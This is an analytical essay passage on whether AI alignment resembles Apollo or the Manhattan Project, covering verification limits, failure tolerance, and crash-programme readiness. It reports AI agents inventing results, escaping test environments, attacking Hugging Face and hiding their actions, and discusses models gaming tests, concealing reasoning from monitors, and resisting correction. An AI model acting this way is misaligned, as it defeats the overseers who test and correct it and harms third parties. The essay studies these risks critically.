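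Checking even simple properties of one common type of neural network is NP-complete, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. For more general systems, it is undecidable whether a system always satisfies some alignment requirement, meaning that no procedure can answer correctly in every case. Testing cannot settle the question either, because a finite number of tests cannot cover an unlimited range of inputs.

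These are worst-case results. No program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs do. Großmann accepts that narrow problems are solvable under restricted conditions, but argues that anyone who wants a general guarantee must consider the worst case. Apollo had no such guarantee, and NASA's target allowed one landing mission in ten to fail, so the lack of a guarantee does not show that an acceptable level of safety is out of reach.

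The acceptable failure rate may be much lower for AI because people use it so often. If a system fails dangerously once in a million uses and people use it a billion times a day, it will fail dangerously a thousand times a day. Stuart Russell thinks alignment is possible, but he thinks companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. He doesn't expect them to do so without regulation.

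In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso argues that getting AI systems to do what people intend is "basically happening" already, and describes current models as nice and somewhat naive, like the world's smartest 12-year-old. But this is evidence about systems that people can still mostly understand. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told *Transformer* that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman.

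Engineers have sometimes managed without a complete theory, as when they fitted steam boilers with safety valves before physicists had finished thermodynamics. But the aim of boiler safety was simple, to keep the pressure too low to burst the boiler, and engineers could read the pressure from a gauge. Boilers also exploded one at a time, so engineers could learn from each explosion while physicists developed the theory.

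### A decisive test

Everyone who watched the Trinity test knew that the bomb worked. No single event can show that a system is aligned, because an aligned system must never do certain things. *Is alignment even falsifiable?* points out that one example of misaligned behaviour is enough to show that a model is misaligned, while no number of good examples shows that it is aligned. Cryptographers face the same problem with ciphers.

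A bad outcome may not prove that an AI system was misaligned. Großmann imagines a system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its makers would have been delighted. If transformers later did great harm, people could look back and call the system misaligned, although nobody could have foreseen the harm at the time. Anyone who defines misalignment by its consequences can therefore apply the word to almost any disaster afterwards. Großmann recommends judging an action by what people could have known beforehand, as courts do in negligence cases.

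Developers can make alignment at least partly measurable by writing down in advance what a system may do, so that other people can count the violations. In May 2026, METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, published a report using internal models and information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by inventing results or escaping from a restricted test environment. Researchers can therefore measure misalignment, at least where they can see it, but they have no result that would make further measurement unnecessary.

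### Parts that fit together

Apollo's managers could give the lander to one company and the main ship to another because documents specified everything that passed between them. Alignment has no such documents, and it is not clear what the parts are. CIFAR's *Fonds d'alignement* (2025), a Canadian call for research proposals, listed about a dozen relevant fields, including cryptography, game theory, cognitive science, interpretability and the monitoring of AI systems. The list is a sensible way to recruit researchers, but it consists of fields rather than components, and nobody has shown that progress in all of them would add up to an aligned system.

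Großmann argues that a group of aligned systems may itself be misaligned. In one experiment he cites, researchers compared single models with teams of models, all trained to follow Claude's constitution. The teams achieved more of their business goals but did worse on ethical criteria. In another, changing the order in which agents spoke to one another substantially altered the group's decisions, even with the same models and instructions. Answers that are harmless individually can also add up to dangerous information.

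He acknowledges that none of these studies showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so they do not prove that aligned agents can form a misaligned system. They do show that testing each agent separately is not enough. NASA had the same problem with spacecraft and dealt with it by keeping connections few and simple. That would be hard to copy with AI agents, because they communicate in ordinary language and can pass almost anything to one another.

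### Failures that people can survive

Michael Dickens argues in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* that alignment might be easy and still go fatally wrong. He disputes Hubinger's confidence that developers would succeed if alignment were at the steam-engine level of Olah's scale. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and in 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle. Earlier steam engines had not needed brakes because pumps stand still. Cugnot built his vehicle without them and is said to have driven it into a wall. Dickens asks the reader to imagine designing that vehicle in 1765, without ever having heard of brakes, and dying if anything is wrong with it.

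In his main scenario, developers align an AI system that is not quite powerful enough to be a threat, then scale it up. Their methods fail on the new system. They could fix the problems with a little more work, but the system is clever enough to pass the tests that caught its predecessor, and it escapes before they notice the failure. In another scenario, developers know how to align the system but skip the work because a competitor is close behind.

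The number of attempts developers get can matter more than how hard the technical problem is. Suppose developers pass through five large jumps in capability, and at each one their methods have a 90% chance of working the first time. If any failure is fatal, the chance of getting through all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the problem is equally hard but they can survive two failures at each jump and try again with the same odds, each jump succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1³, or 0.999, and the chance of getting through all five is above 99%.

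Several commenters disagreed with Dickens. One argued that building superintelligence would be a continuous process, in which developers train many smaller versions first. The same commenter argued that Dickens had moved from saying that a fatal new problem could appear at any step to saying that one probably would, which is a fair criticism of the word "likely" in his title.

Smaller steps don't necessarily reduce the total risk. If developers replace the five jumps with fifty steps, each with a 99% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99^50, or about 61%, which is hardly better than with five jumps. Gradual progress helps if it reduces the risk of each step by a larger factor than it increases the number of steps, or if it makes failures small enough to survive.

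Another commenter asked whether a slightly misaligned system might want to correct itself, as a person might want to break a bad habit. Someone replied that it would correct its mistakes by its own standards. If developers aimed for human flourishing but trained the system toward a subtly different goal, it would get better at pursuing that goal and would resist attempts to change it.

Optimists argue that AI development already provides the kind of feedback that rocketry had. Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer, compares it to building bridges, where engineers learn from one collapse how to design the next bridge. He expects no single new model to gain a decisive advantage, because models are expensive, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far progressed smoothly. Leike says that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Researchers also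 create small failures on purpose by training models to misbehave and then trying to correct them.

The argument that developers can learn from failures is persuasive for current AI systems. Rocket engineers learned from explosions because the explosions were obvious and usually killed nobody. The Shuttle's managers had more than 20 years of evidence about falling foam, but each safe landing reassured them. Developers could make the same mistake with an AI system whose failures are subtle. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for overseeing stronger models have worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

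Dickens's scenario of a rushed developer still applies even if the optimists are right about the technology. He puts the chance of extinction at roughly 10% if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence. *Notes from a talk originally given at my alma mater* gives a similar figure, at least 10%, although it does not treat making an AI system prioritise the intended goals as hard. Both numbers are guesses, but they show that someone can think the technical problem is fairly easy and still expect considerable danger.

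### A system that can work against its makers

An AI system, unlike an O-ring, may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model has a fault that shows in 1% of situations. If the tests are a fair sample of those situations, 500 of them have a 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%, chance of revealing the fault. If the model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, the fault shows in only 0.1% of tests, and the chance of catching it falls to about 39%. If the model recognises every test, running more tests will not reveal the fault.

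Großmann cites experimental evidence of this problem. Monitoring became less reliable when agents had information about it, and training models against a monitor that read their written reasoning could teach them to hide their intentions. Models trained on texts describing safety tests also refused more harmful requests in those tests, so their scores may have overstated their safety.

In July 2026 several AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers the reports that OpenAI and two outside firms published in August. According to Großmann's account of METR's investigation, agents recognised that the attack was outside what their makers had intended but carried on. One said it did so because the task was impossible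 and other agents were doing the same.

This looks more like determination to finish a task than a settled plan against OpenAI, so it is weak evidence for the kind of long-term scheming that Hubinger fears. It is better evidence that instructions and barriers can fail together, since the same determination led the agents to ignore instructions and break through barriers. METR now wants independent investigators to establish which models were involved in such incidents, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. Shuttle investigators asked similar questions, but they were examining wreckage, whereas some of the agents in METR's 44 incidents tried to hide what they had done.

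Cryptography is the historical case closest to alignment, because its designers expect intelligent opponents. But those opponents are outside the system, and the cipher itself does only what its designers specified.

### Whether alignment is ready for a crash programme

If alignment were like Apollo, a government could speed it up with money. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) discusses when this becomes possible, although for building human-level AI, not aligning it. The paper uses a problem's "surface area" to mean how easily people can divide it and work on the pieces at the same time. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40% of its national income on the military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what to spend the money on, as they did by 1942.

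Crash programmes can also start too early. From 1983 to 1993 the US military's research agency spent about $100 million a year on what people would now call general AI. Levin and Maas think the agency misjudged how much of the basic science was missing.

They propose six signs that a problem is ready. The table applies them to alignment.

| Sign | What to look for | Alignment in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
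| Mapped sub-problems | Pieces that would solve the whole if solved separately | Many pieces, but no proof that they are enough |
| Known returns | How results depend on money, data and computing power | Unknown beyond failures that tests can measure |
| Use of capital | Progress that depends on equipment more than on rare talent | Growing, since AI systems now do some of the research |
| Parallel approaches | Several ways round each obstacle | Yes, but many share the same weaknesses |
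| Fast feedback | Quick tests of each idea | Minutes or hours for measurable failures, none for superhuman systems |
| Behaviour of insiders | Experts who know how to use a much larger budget | Mixed, though Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on effort |

By these signs, part of alignment is ready for a crash programme. More money would probably reduce the failures that researchers can already measure, such as flattery and simple deception. It is much less clear what a large programme would achieve for systems that people cannot reliably judge.

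Levin and Maas also consider a future in which no crash programme is ever useful, because one unexpected discovery suddenly makes existing systems work. They think this is unlikely, since the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and the big physics experiments all needed large-scale engineering. But these are all famous large projects, which would be expected to need a lot of engineering, and a list of famous discoveries would have supported the opposite conclusion.

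### What a few cases can support

The Manhattan Project and Apollo both had most of the advantages that alignment seems to lack, so comparing the two projects cannot show which advantages were essential. Two successes in two attempts would be weak evidence even if the projects had been picked at random.

Some researchers who compare AI with nuclear technology know about this problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from the nuclear age. In some of these works, researchers warn that they have only one case, that the historical record may be biased, and that nobody can rerun history to see what would have happened otherwise.

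Hatz nevertheless finds the comparisons useful, mainly because few of their uses require AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely. Researchers can borrow vocabulary from the nuclear age to describe rivalry between powerful states. Bold proposals are also easier to discuss because governments once seriously considered putting atomic energy under international control. The history contains warnings too. For example, Soviet spies got past the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. The philosopher Toby Ord takes this as a reason not to leave safety research until just before powerful AI arrives, because rivals would probably be close behind.

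A single case can justify a warning, because it shows that something can go wrong. But the prediction that alignment will follow Apollo's pattern is justified only if the two problems are alike in the ways that made Apollo succeed.

### Questions to ask of a comparison

These questions help in judging a claim that alignment is "like Apollo" or "one idea away":

- What does the speaker mean by alignment, and for which systems? A technique that makes today's models follow instructions may do nothing to prevent a takeover by much more capable ones.
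- What result would show that the work was finished, and could a system that recognised the test produce the same result?
- If alignment is like Apollo, what are its parts, and what reason is there to think that they would be enough together?
- If one idea is missing, what work would remain once somebody had found it, and how would other researchers know that it was right?
- What happens after the first serious failure? Would anyone notice it, and would they get another try?
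- Did the speaker choose the historical example because it succeeded, and would the argument still hold without it?
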